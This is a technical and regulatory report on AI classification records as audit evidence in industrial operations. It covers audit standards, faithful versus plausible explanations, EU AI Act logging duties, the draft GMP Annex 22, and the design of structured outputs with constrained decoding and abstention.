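# AI classification records as audit evidence in industrial operations: structured outputs, explanations and provenance

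## What an AI classification record is and what it can be evidence of

An AI classification record is a company's stored entry for one decision by a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It contains the input, the assigned category, some explanation of the decision, and which model ran and when. Industrial plants keep these records for shift logs, inspection photographs and alarms, to search them later and to show auditors how the classifier reached a decision.

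In an invented example, a plant operator near the end of a night shift types "P-204 seal weeping, gland tightened, watch next shift" into the log. The shaft seal on pump P-204 is leaking slowly. The operator has tightened the gland (the collar that squeezes packing around the shaft) and wants the next crew to watch the seal. A language model files the entry under "equipment degradation", one of eight categories on the plant's list, and adds the reason "A leaking shaft seal indicates wear." Eleven months later, an auditor opens the record and wants to know what it proves.

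### Classifiers and the records they leave

Plants use three main kinds of classifier. The first takes rows from a table of sensor readings, such as a pump's vibration, bearing temperature and discharge pressure, and computes a score for each possible category. The second, an image network, uses many layers of arithmetic to turn the pixels of a photograph into scores, such as one each for "crack", "porosity" and "sound" for a picture of a weld. Both usually learn from examples that people have already sorted. Neither outputs a reason in words, so a plant that wants one has to compute it with a separate method.

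*A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2025) points out that language models can often sort maintenance logs with few or no labelled examples, whereas older text classifiers needed large sets of them. Language models can also help write the list of categories. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026), a model draws up failure codes from ISO 14224, a standard for equipment reliability data, and work orders that fit none of these codes with much confidence lead to new ones. A language model generates the reason for its answer the same way it generates the answer, one piece of text after another. Auditors should be slow to trust these reasons because they take so little effort to produce.

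Whatever the classifier, the record has the same parts:

| Part | What it is | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The material that the classifier sorted | The operator's sentence, word for word |
| Label | The category assigned, from a fixed list | "Equipment degradation" |
| Confidence score | A number for how likely the label is to be right | 0.91 |
| Explanation | An account of why this label came out | "A leaking shaft seal indicates wear." |
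| Provenance | Which input, model, settings, software and people produced the output | Model version, instructions, time of the run, the supervisor who accepted the label |

A confidence score of 0.91 can be read as "right about 91 times in 100" only if someone has compared such scores with the outcomes and found that they agree, a property called calibration. Often nobody has made that comparison. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system similar to the pump case. A language model labelled 16,316 maintenance records from 280 wind turbines. It was asked to give each proposed label a one-sentence rationale, a confidence tier (High, Medium or Low) and, where needed, a flag for human review. The software accepted a label only if the tier was High and there was no flag. The paper describes the tier as the model's own assessment,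 not a calibrated probability, so an "accepted" label is one that passed this rule, and its correctness had to be checked separately.

### What auditors count as evidence

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), also known as ISO 19011, covers audits of how an organisation runs its quality, safety or environmental work. The current fourth edition replaced the 2018 one in May 2026. It applies to a company auditing itself or its suppliers, and outside certifiers can use it too. ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence, such as a regulation, a contract or the plant's own procedure. The pump record is therefore evidence only in relation to particular requirements. If the procedure requires a supervisor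 to review every reported leak within one shift, the record bears on whether that happened, but not on whether the plant calibrates its pressure gauges.

Financial auditors work under a different standard, ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). They might come across the pump record if the company used a year of labels to estimate its repair costs. The board published a proposed revision in August 2026 and, according to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), is taking comments until 15 December, so the existing standard still applies. That standard explains what makes evidence good or bad more fully than ISO's definition does, and its explanation applies well to plant records. The Irish version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), divides the explanation into relevance, reliability and sufficiency.

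Relevance is the logical connection between a piece of information and the point under test, and it depends on the direction of the test. IAASA gives the example of a company's unpaid bills. An auditor can test the bills recorded in the books for overstatement, but that test does not reveal understatement, which requires looking at later payments and suppliers' statements. Similarly, an auditor can check whether a plant's classifier uses the label "equipment degradation" too often by pulling entries with that label, but has to pull entries with all the other labels to find degradation it missed. A plant that provides only the entries labelled as degradation lets the auditor test at most for overuse of the label.

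The reliability of information depends on its source, its type and the conditions under which someone obtained it, including the company's controls over making and keeping its records. IAASA gives some rules of thumb for this. Originals are more reliable than copies, documents are more reliable than spoken accounts, and what the auditor observes directly is more reliable than what the auditor infers or hears about.

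Sufficiency is the quantity of audit evidence. Auditors need more evidence when risk is higher and less when the evidence is better, but IAASA warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Ten thousand records from one misconfigured classifier can all share the same fault.

Another of IAASA's rules of thumb is that evidence is more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the organisation. One reason is that a company has a stake in how its own account reads. Another is that a fault in its systems will affect everything they produce, so two outputs can agree and both be wrong. If a separate source agrees, an error is less likely, because both sources would have to have made the same mistake independently. For P-204, the label, the score and the reason all came from one run of one model, so their agreement is very weak evidence. A mechanic's note from stripping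 the pump is better evidence because the mechanic, though employed by the plant, looked at the seal rather than the log entry. A report from the seal's manufacturer on the returned part comes from outside the company. IAASA allows for exceptions, since an outside source may not know the subject. A manufacturer may also prefer to blame the installation.

IAASA also holds that asking people questions is ordinarily not enough to show that a control works. A model's written reason is at best equivalent to a person's answer, so it is ordinarily not enough either.

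The proposed revision of ISA 500 would go further in the same direction. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), information would become audit evidence only once the auditor had applied audit procedures to it, and the current requirement to consider its reliability would become a requirement to evaluate it. Auditors would weigh its accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The revision is still a draft, but under it a database of classification records would be only information until an auditor had applied audit procedures to it.

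### Three questions to put to a record

An auditor can ask three separate questions about the pump record: whether this model gave this output for this input at this time (authenticity), whether the label is right (correctness), and whether the stated reason is what produced the label (faithfulness). Answering one does not answer the others. Auditors know a similar distinction from stock counts, where IAASA says that evidence that inventory exists "is not a substitute for" evidence of what it is worth.

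A record can be inauthentic even when its label is correct and its explanation is accurate. Suppose P-204's seal was wearing out and the label did depend on the words about the leak, but the classifier was offline that night. A week later, after the pump had tripped, an engineer ran the backlog through it and, with no intent to deceive, stamped each result with the time of the original log entry. An auditor checking whether the plant had an automatic warning before the trip would wrongly conclude from the record that it did.

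Technical protection helps with only part of this. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a software library that links each stored event to the previous one by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, so that a later edit, deletion or insertion breaks the chain. In 2,000 randomised trials, the verification routine flagged every alteration. Nakrani states that the design assumes honest recording at capture and does not check whether the captured information is true. The engineer's wrong timestamp, or a wrong label, would therefore enter the chain like any other value and pass every later check.

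Suppose the record is authentic (the model ran when the record shows it did) and the reason is faithful (the output did depend on "seal weeping"), but the label is wrong. A packed gland should drip a little to cool and lubricate the packing, and this plant's coding manual puts a gland adjustment under "routine work" unless the leak persists. In this case the leak stopped, and the mechanic found no wear. The faithful reason is useful here because it points to the classifier's mistake of treating any leak as damage.

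Whether a label is correct depends on how its category is defined, and problems often start with that definition. One record in Malyi and colleagues' study describes technicians who inspected the pipes of a gearbox cooler and then removed corrosion from them. The model proposed "Inspection", although its instructions defined inspection as checks without immediate repair, and Malyi and colleagues call that label contestable. When the first author compared 800 of the records with their source text, the approval rate was 94.8% for the code of the affected system and 77.5% for the failure mode, which takes more interpretation. The test behind the 94.8% was lenient, since a code that the workflow had left unchanged passed unless the text clearly contradicted it. The comparison also checked labels only against the text, so a label could pass even if the technician had misjudged the machine.

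In the last case, the record is authentic, the seal is worn and the label is right, but the stated reason did not produce the label. Most earlier entries about P-204 concerned a run of bearing trouble, and the model's instructions included a dozen of them as examples, so the model now gives the label "equipment degradation" to nearly any entry containing that tag. It would give "P-204 repainted" the same label but might not give it to "P-311 seal weeping". The sentence about the leaking seal is sound engineering, but nothing it describes affected the output. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that the classifier recognises leaks and expect it to catch the next one on another pump.

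### Faithful and plausible explanations

The terms for this last failure come from research on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have one property without the other. The stated reason for P-204 is plausible but unfaithful, while "The entry contains the tag P-204" would be faithful but implausible to most engineers. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its principles for explainable AI, which separately require that explanations be understandable to users and that they correctly reflect the system's process.

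Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on the belief that it is faithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because that would require knowing how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need an explanation. So a supervisor's tick beside "reason makes sense" is evidence only that the explanation seemed plausible.

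Helpfulness to users is no better as a test of whether an explanation is true, and they show this with a made-up system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, even though the highlights would not describe how the system works. If a plant finds that its operators do better with explanations switched on, that is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the explanations are true.

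Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the model computed, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness will probably never be found. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. Researchers cannot observe the model's process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can vary by task and model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. The proxies can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the differences to which altered inputs a test compares, how it assesses the model's responses, and how it combines the results into one figure. A supplier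 that claims its explanations are "92% faithful" therefore needs to name the test for the figure to mean much.

### Explaining one outcome and documenting the process

So far "explanation" has meant an account of one label on one entry, but companies often give auditors a description of how they chose, tested and supervise the system and call that an explanation too. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes the two. Outcome-based explanations cover the result of a particular decision, while process-based explanations show that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. The ICO wrote mainly for people affected by decisions about them, rather than for decisions about equipment such as P-204, but it names auditors among the audiences, and the distinction fits a plant with little adjustment.

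For the pump entry, the process side would include the written definitions of the eight categories, the test results from before the system went live, the name of whoever approved the current model version, and the rule for sending doubtful entries to a person. The outcome side is the reason attached to this entry and any evidence that the reason is faithful. Legal duties differ in which of the two they require.

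A test result and an explanation support different conclusions. If the plant tested the classifier on 500 entries and found 460 labels right, an auditor has some grounds to expect that the P-204 label is right, provided that the test entries resembled the ones the classifier now receives. The test doesn't show why this entry got this label, and the dependence on the tag could go unnoticed among the 460 correct answers. A faithful explanation of the P-204 label would reveal that dependence for this one entry, but it wouldn't show how many other tags have the same effect or whether anyone at the plant was responsible for finding out.

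## Which rules apply and what each requires to be recorded

No AI law yet requires a plant in the European Union to keep a record like the one for P-204. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logs from some industrial systems. Whether it covers a given classifier depends mainly on what the plant supplies and what could happen if the classifier failed. Medicines manufacturers may also face separate rules, still in draft, that cover explanations in more detail.

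### Which classifiers the AI Act treats as high-risk

The Act's logging duties apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, set out with the changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an industrial system can qualify as high-risk in two main ways. Article 6(2) and Annex III cover safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 6(1) and Annex I cover AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, where product law requires an outside body to assess it. The Annex I list includes pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

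Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* redefined in July 2026. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

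Suppose P-204 pumps drinking water for a town. A classifier that files shift-log entries so that engineers can search them is probably not a safety component. But if the crews stop reading the log and visit only the equipment that the classifier flags, a misfiled entry about a chlorine leak could lead to an injury, and the waterworks would struggle to argue that the software is only a filing aid. An alarm classifier that hides low-priority alarms from the control room is a clearer case of a safety component. If P-204 belongs to a paint factory instead, neither classifier falls under the water-supply entry, however dangerous its failure, because the factory supplies none of the listed services. The factory's weld camera would probably fall outside Annex I too, since a camera that inspects a pressure vessel in the workshop is not normally part of the vessel.

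The waterworks might still argue that its classifier performs only a narrow procedural task, a ground under Article 6(3) for treating a listed system as not high-risk. The provider must document that assessment. The Commission proposed to stop registering such systems, but the law firm Cooley reports that the Parliament and the member states kept registration in a simplified form. An auditor can therefore ask for both the written assessment and the registration.

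The European Union moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, which also lists pressure equipment law, to Section B. Most of the Act's high-risk provisions, including Article 12 on logging, therefore no longer apply to machines directly. For example, the maker of a robot cell whose vision system stops the arm when a person steps in will follow machinery law, which EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes as now the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's own, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Article 12 and Article 19, on how long providers keep logs, among others, but not Article 26, which requires users to keep logs. The owner of the robot cell may therefore have a machine that can log but no duty under these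 new requirements to keep the logs.

For products still in Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection. It can limit the Act's requirements there, including those in Articles 12 and 19.

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. A system lawfully on the market or in service before its date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A plant that expects to rely on this exemption needs provenance records now, because it will have to show when the classifier went into service and enough about the model, instructions and settings to demonstrate that the design has not changed significantly.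 It is debatable whether replacing a language model with its successor counts as a significant change, so a plant would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

### What the Act requires in the logs, and for how long

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must capture events that help identify when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. It must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the user's monitoring in operation.

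The EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by face: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For industrial systems, the contents have to be inferred from the Act's general purposes for logging. The log for the waterworks' alarm classifier should probably include the alarms and their labels, because it is hard to see how anyone could identify a risky situation without them. The case for including the model's stated reason is much weaker, since Article 12 doesn't mention explanations and a log can show that the classifier hid a high-pressure alarm without showing why. Plants could sensibly borrow two items from the list for remote identification, the input and the name of whoever checked the result.

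The Act requires both providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides differently. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A plant that builds its own classifier on a bought language model is usually both.

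The auditor in the pump example arrived after eleven months. A plant that deleted its logs after six would have had no relevant logs to show, though its managers might have believed they were complying. The Act doesn't specify how long a period "suited to the purpose" of a degradation classifier is, but it is probably much longer than the minimum, because a seal can take years to wear out.

The words "under their control" matter when the model runs on a supplier's computers, because the plant may hold only the request it sent and the answer it received, while the supplier knows which model version produced the answer. Article 25(4), as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement is the natural place to require version numbers and notice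 of changes.

### Whether anyone can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article expressly excludes critical infrastructure and does not cover Annex I products, the two categories that industrial systems usually fall under.

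A plant could still come under Article 86 by using the classifier in staff appraisals, because Annex III also lists AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the plant added "operator error" to its categories and managers counted those labels for each operator when setting bonuses, the classifier would have a purpose that Annex III lists, and an operator who lost a bonus could ask for an explanation. If the plant had bought the classifier as a maintenance tool, the change of purpose would make the plant its provider. The original supplier would then have to hand over documentation and describe known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

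The postponement does not cover Article 86, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The right therefore probably has little practical effect before then.

### The two logging standards

The Act leaves the engineering detail to standards, and two for logging are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how they fit together. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, contains the technical specification, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, ties that specification to the Act. Once the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it can be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

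The 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the possible parts of a log entry as a timestamp, an identifier for the source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The data can include inputs and outputs such as classifications. Three kinds of trigger start an entry:

- **Operation:** a software error, an unusual input, or a user's request and its outcome.
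- **Automated monitoring:** for example, a check that detects drift, a gradual change that makes a model less suited to its inputs.
- **Human oversight:** a person intervening, for instance by overriding an output.

Much of the draft is about justifying logging choices. The technical documentation must explain why the organisation logs some events and not others, how accurate the timestamps are and what the system does if the log's memory fills up. A timestamp must record when the event happened, so the engineer who gave the backlog results the times of the original log entries would have broken this rule.

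The German engineering association VDE summarises the rest of the draft in *EU AI Act* (2025). Entries must include details of errors and how the system handled them, along with context such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The summary does not list a reason for each output as required information.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For P-204, such an account would establish that the approved model version ran on a shift-log entry, as intended, but not whether the label depended on the leaking seal or on the tag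 number.

CEN also ties the level of traceability to the possible harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, logs have to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For slow failures such as corrosion, that could be far longer than the Act's six-month minimum. The provider has to keep reassessing which events to log, since logging needs often become clear only once a system is running.

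Neither standard is ready to certify against. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists the European version with a final-draft prefix. CEN submitted prEN 18229-1 for comment on 28 May 2026 and gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date, which would leave providers about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. Plant operators designing a record now can use the drafts as checklists, but the wording may change.

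### Medicines: the draft Annex 22

Medicines manufacturers in the EU work under good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules with annexes on particular subjects. The draft annex on AI is *Annex 22* from PIC/S, a scheme through which national medicines inspectorates cooperate. It covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that checks filled vials for particles and accepts or rejects them.

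Section 8 covers explanations. During model testing, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to a classification. Where applicable, it should use a feature attribution method, such as SHAP or LIME, or a heat map that highlights the influential parts of an image. Someone must review those features before the manufacturer approves the test results. If the heat maps for rejected vials highlight a reflection on the glass instead of the particle, the reviewer has grounds to refuse approval even if every rejection was correct. Because this section applies to testing, it does not require a heat map for each vial that the line rejects in normal production. A production record without an explanation could therefore comply if the test file contained the attributions.

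Section 9 likewise requires the system, where applicable, to log a confidence score for each classification during testing. The manufacturer must also set an appropriate threshold so that the model classifies only when suitable. For very low scores, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a label. The draft does not require the scores to be calibrated, so an inflated score could put a vial above the threshold.

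Section 10 covers the system in use. The manufacturer has to document and evaluate any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, including a change to the physical objects the model takes as input, such as a new shape of vial. If it decides not to retest after a change, it must fully justify the decision. It should also have measures to detect unauthorised changes, check performance regularly and watch for inputs that drift from those the model was tested on.

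When a person makes the final decision with the model's help and the manufacturer has tested the model less as a result, PIC/S requires records of the human review process. This may mean reviewing every output according to a procedure.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes why records of single reviews may not be enough in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client had built a tool that read reports of manufacturing deviations and proposed a risk class for each, which the quality team then approved. Each classification looked reasonable on its own. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results by site, they found that one packaging site never received a rating above medium, although some of its deviations should have been rated high. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile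 products, and it gave low or medium ratings to reports that lacked familiar words such as "sterile". The client then required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on. Each record could have been authentic, complete and signed by a competent reviewer, but the site had to be a searchable field for anyone to notice the pattern.

### Language models in critical manufacturing

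The draft annex covers only models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. It therefore excludes generative AI and language models, and says manufacturers should not use them in critical applications. Manufacturers may use these models elsewhere if qualified people remain responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable. Under the draft, a language model could help sort routine maintenance notes in a medicines plant, but it should not decide which deviations affect product quality.

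The draft excludes language models partly because they cannot easily meet several of its requirements. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that manufacturers have to keep test data separate from training data, but they rarely know what a bought language model was trained on. A model's explanations may also be written after the fact, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

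Industry objected to the exclusion in the consultation, which ran from July to October 2025. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* (2026) reports that many respondents thought guidance should not categorically prohibit a technology and preferred rules that depend on how critical the use is and what controls surround it. The European Medicines Agency's notes of a February 2026 meeting record about 1,300 comments on the draft (EMA, 2026). Industry associations at that meeting asked the agency to allow language models even in critical uses, provided there was a robust framework for managing the risk, but the regulators took no position.

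The agency has since reopened the question. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 at which experts considered whether guardrails, meaning controls that block or catch bad outputs, could make such uses acceptable. The questions included how reliably guardrails can detect fabricated data, whether they do enough for auditability and traceability, and whether any critical decisions would be off limits under every combination of guardrails and human oversight. The question about auditability and traceability is hard to answer without the kind of record this report covers.

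In February the agency expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. By 16 June it had moved publication to early 2027, according to meeting minutes (EMA, 2026), and on 4 November Pharmaceutical Online still described the text as a consultation draft. A medicines manufacturer planning to use a language model for a critical classification would be taking a risk on what the final wording will allow.

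### Government guidance on operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the controller that starts and stops a pump. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance is advisory and addresses owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It keeps people responsible for functional safety and advises against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology, a position close to that of the draft Annex 22.

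In their guidance, CISA and its partners warn of models that drift over time and of AI that leads to safety processes being bypassed. A plant can hardly detect drift without dated inputs, outputs and model versions from far enough back to compare. It also can't reconstruct a bypass without knowing who accepted or overrode an output, and when. The guidance creates no legal duty to keep such records, but these risks give plants a strong reason to do so.

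### Where an explanation is required, and whether it must be faithful

None of these texts requires anyone to show that an explanation is faithful. Articles 12, 19 and 26 and the two logging standards are about logs. Article 86 requires an explanation but sets no test for whether it matches what produced the output. A deployer could answer much of a request by describing the procedure and the AI's part in it, although an answer that misstated the main elements of the decision would hardly be "meaningful".

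The feature review in the draft Annex 22 is meant to ensure that the model bases its decisions on relevant features, but it works only if the attributions are faithful to the model. A misleading heat map could lead a careful reviewer to approve a model that rejects vials because of reflections. The draft names attribution methods but doesn't require their results to be checked against the model's behaviour, so a manufacturer could follow its wording with untested heat maps.

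| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What must be logged or kept | Explanation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Events that make risks, modifications and operation traceable | No |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Law; same dates | Logs under the provider's or deployer's control, for at least six months | No |
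| AI Act, Article 86 | Law; little practical effect before December 2027 | No logging duty of its own | Yes, for affected people, but not for critical infrastructure or Annex I products; no faithfulness test |
| New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | To reflect Articles 12 and 19 | Not yet settled |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Errors, their handling and context such as times and components | No |
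| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 | Events chosen by risk, with longer retention for irreversible harm | No |
| GMP Annex 22 | Draft; publication planned for early 2027 | Features and confidence scores in testing; changes, monitoring and some human reviews in use | Yes, in testing; no faithfulness test |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Published; advisory | No binding duty | No binding duty |

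## Designing the output: fields, allowed values, confidence and abstention

None of these rules gives a layout for the record, so each plant has to design its own. The first decision is which fields software copies from the source and which the model fills in. Copying is safer wherever possible, because a model that retypes the time of a log entry may get it wrong, and an auditor who finds one wrong time has reason to doubt the others.

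### Fields to copy and fields to infer

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and the audit trail. The model received the whole log and the output format in a single prompt and wrote the whole summary in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which listed the sections that each summary had to fill. Some sections lacked their subfields and others held empty lists, and the team couldn't identify a pattern. A crew reading such a summary couldn't tell a quiet shift from one whose events the model had left out.

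The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the input. It did for over half the fields, including times, entry identifiers, and the operator's own severity levels and descriptions. Other fields needed interpretation, such as the type of event, whether a problem was still active, and which follow-up tasks a handover note contained. The exercise took hours rather than days and produced a registry, a file that marks which fields software must copy and which need the model.

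The registry led to a pipeline with four passes:

1. Software copies the fields that have a source and puts the events in time order.
2. The model reads the log and answers only the questions that the registry leaves to it, such as which section an entry belongs in. It attaches each answer to the entry's identifier, `log_entry_id`.
3. Software joins the answers to the copied fields by that identifier. If the model has also returned a value for a copied field and it differs from the source, the software keeps the source value and logs both as a violation.
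4. The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to particular log entries and assesses its confidence in the link.

The join in the third pass prevents the model from misplacing records, an error that is easy to miss. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) found that models writing JSON can keep every value intact and still put whole records in the wrong place. In a shift summary, a correct description of P-204's leak could appear under the heading for P-311. Because the join matches records by identifier, the model never has to place them. The model can still return a wrong identifier, so the software should also check that each identifier exists and occurs only once.

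The pipeline raised compliance with the contract from 0% to 47% on 15 synthetic shift logs. In every shift that still failed, the operator had logged no system conditions. Sometimes the software needed at least one source entry before it could write "nothing to report", and sometimes the log was empty or the model returned no follow-up tasks. In each case the team made the software record what it had examined and that it had found nothing. For follow-up tasks, for example, the software stored the number of conditions and the length of the handover note. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%, and it stayed at 100% when the team switched to another model.

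The 100% figure means that every required section was present and had content. It doesn't measure whether the model chose the right type of event. The logs were invented, and the team hadn't checked its registry against what subject experts expected. Auditors would rely on the evidence-mapping pass's links more than on anything else the model writes, but Microsoft calls that pass the newest and least validated part of the system.

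If a classifier finds no safety events in a shift, the plant's system should store how many entries it read. Without that number, an auditor looking for missed events can't distinguish a shift with 40 harmless entries from one when the classifier was offline.

### How constrained decoding works

Even a model that answers in valid JSON can invent a label, writing "equipment wear" where the plant's list has "equipment degradation". Constrained decoding prevents this. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then takes these steps:

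1. It works out from the schema which tokens may come next.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token from what is left and starts again with the next one.

In symbols, let p(v) be the model's own probability for token v, and let Z be the sum of p over all the allowed tokens. The new probability q(v) is then:

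q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is allowed, and q(v) = 0 if it is not.

Suppose that each label is a single token and that the schema has no "undecided" option. For some log entry, the model gives 0.30 to "safety event", 0.20 to "equipment degradation" and 0.50 to words outside the list. Masking removes the words outside the list, so Z, the total probability of the allowed labels, is 0.50. Dividing by Z raises "safety event" to 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 and "equipment degradation" to 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. The record shows "safety event" with a score of 0.60, but it doesn't show that the model gave half the probability to words outside the list. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) notes that in a generative model the listed options generally receive less than the full probability, and that the rest "has to be handled somewhere". *WIDE* (2026), a paper on search, notes that a hard constraint forces a specific choice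 even when the query gives too little evidence for one.

Now suppose the plant adds "undecided" to the schema and explains it in the instructions, and 0.35 of the 0.50 probability that was outside the allowed values moves to it. Z is then 0.85. The two original options get 0.35 and 0.24, and "undecided" gets the highest probability, 0.41, so the entry goes to a person.

A model can put probability outside the list even when it is certain about the label. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open models on five text-classification datasets and found that unconstrained models sometimes began with a bullet point or the word "Answer:". A low Z can therefore mean only that the model was about to write a preamble. Z is still worth storing where the software can read token probabilities, because an unusually low value gives a reviewer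 a reason to look at the entry.

The instructions also have to explain when to abstain. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses one wording that tells the model to abstain if it is unsure and another that tells it to abstain if none of the choices is correct. Both situations will occur in a plant. The entry "P-204 noise?" could fit several categories but is too short to settle which, so someone has to ask the operator. An entry about a delivery of office chairs may fit no category, and if such entries are common, the list needs a new category. The record should have a field for the reason the model abstained.

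*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking never makes the correct answer less likely if the schema allows that answer, the prompt and the model's reasoning are held fixed, and the answer is sampled according to the model's probabilities. Masking divides the correct answer's probability by the product of the Z values along the way, a product that is never more than 1. In the example, if "safety event" was correct, its probability doubled. But if the schema leaves out the correct answer, its probability falls to zero. A plant whose list has neither a category for instrument faults nor an "undecided" option will get a wrong label for every instrument fault, even though the records are valid JSON.

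According to *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), suppliers' "structured output" features differ by vendor and version in how strictly they enforce a schema. Plants therefore shouldn't assume that turning on such a feature enforces the whole schema. Checking every output again in the plant's own software takes little effort.

### Valid outputs with wrong answers

Enforcing a schema makes the output valid, but several experiments from 2026 show that validity is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. The most worrying figures come from small models, which plants may want to run on their own machines. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters simple tasks in arithmetic, logic and tracking objects. When the prompt requested JSON without enforcing a schema, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were right. With an enforced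 schema, all the outputs were valid but 11.0% of the answers were right. The share of outputs that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The practical loss in accuracy was smaller than the drop from 19.7% to 11.0% suggests, because many of the right answers given without the schema were in malformed JSON that other software couldn't have used. One of the three models did better with the schema.

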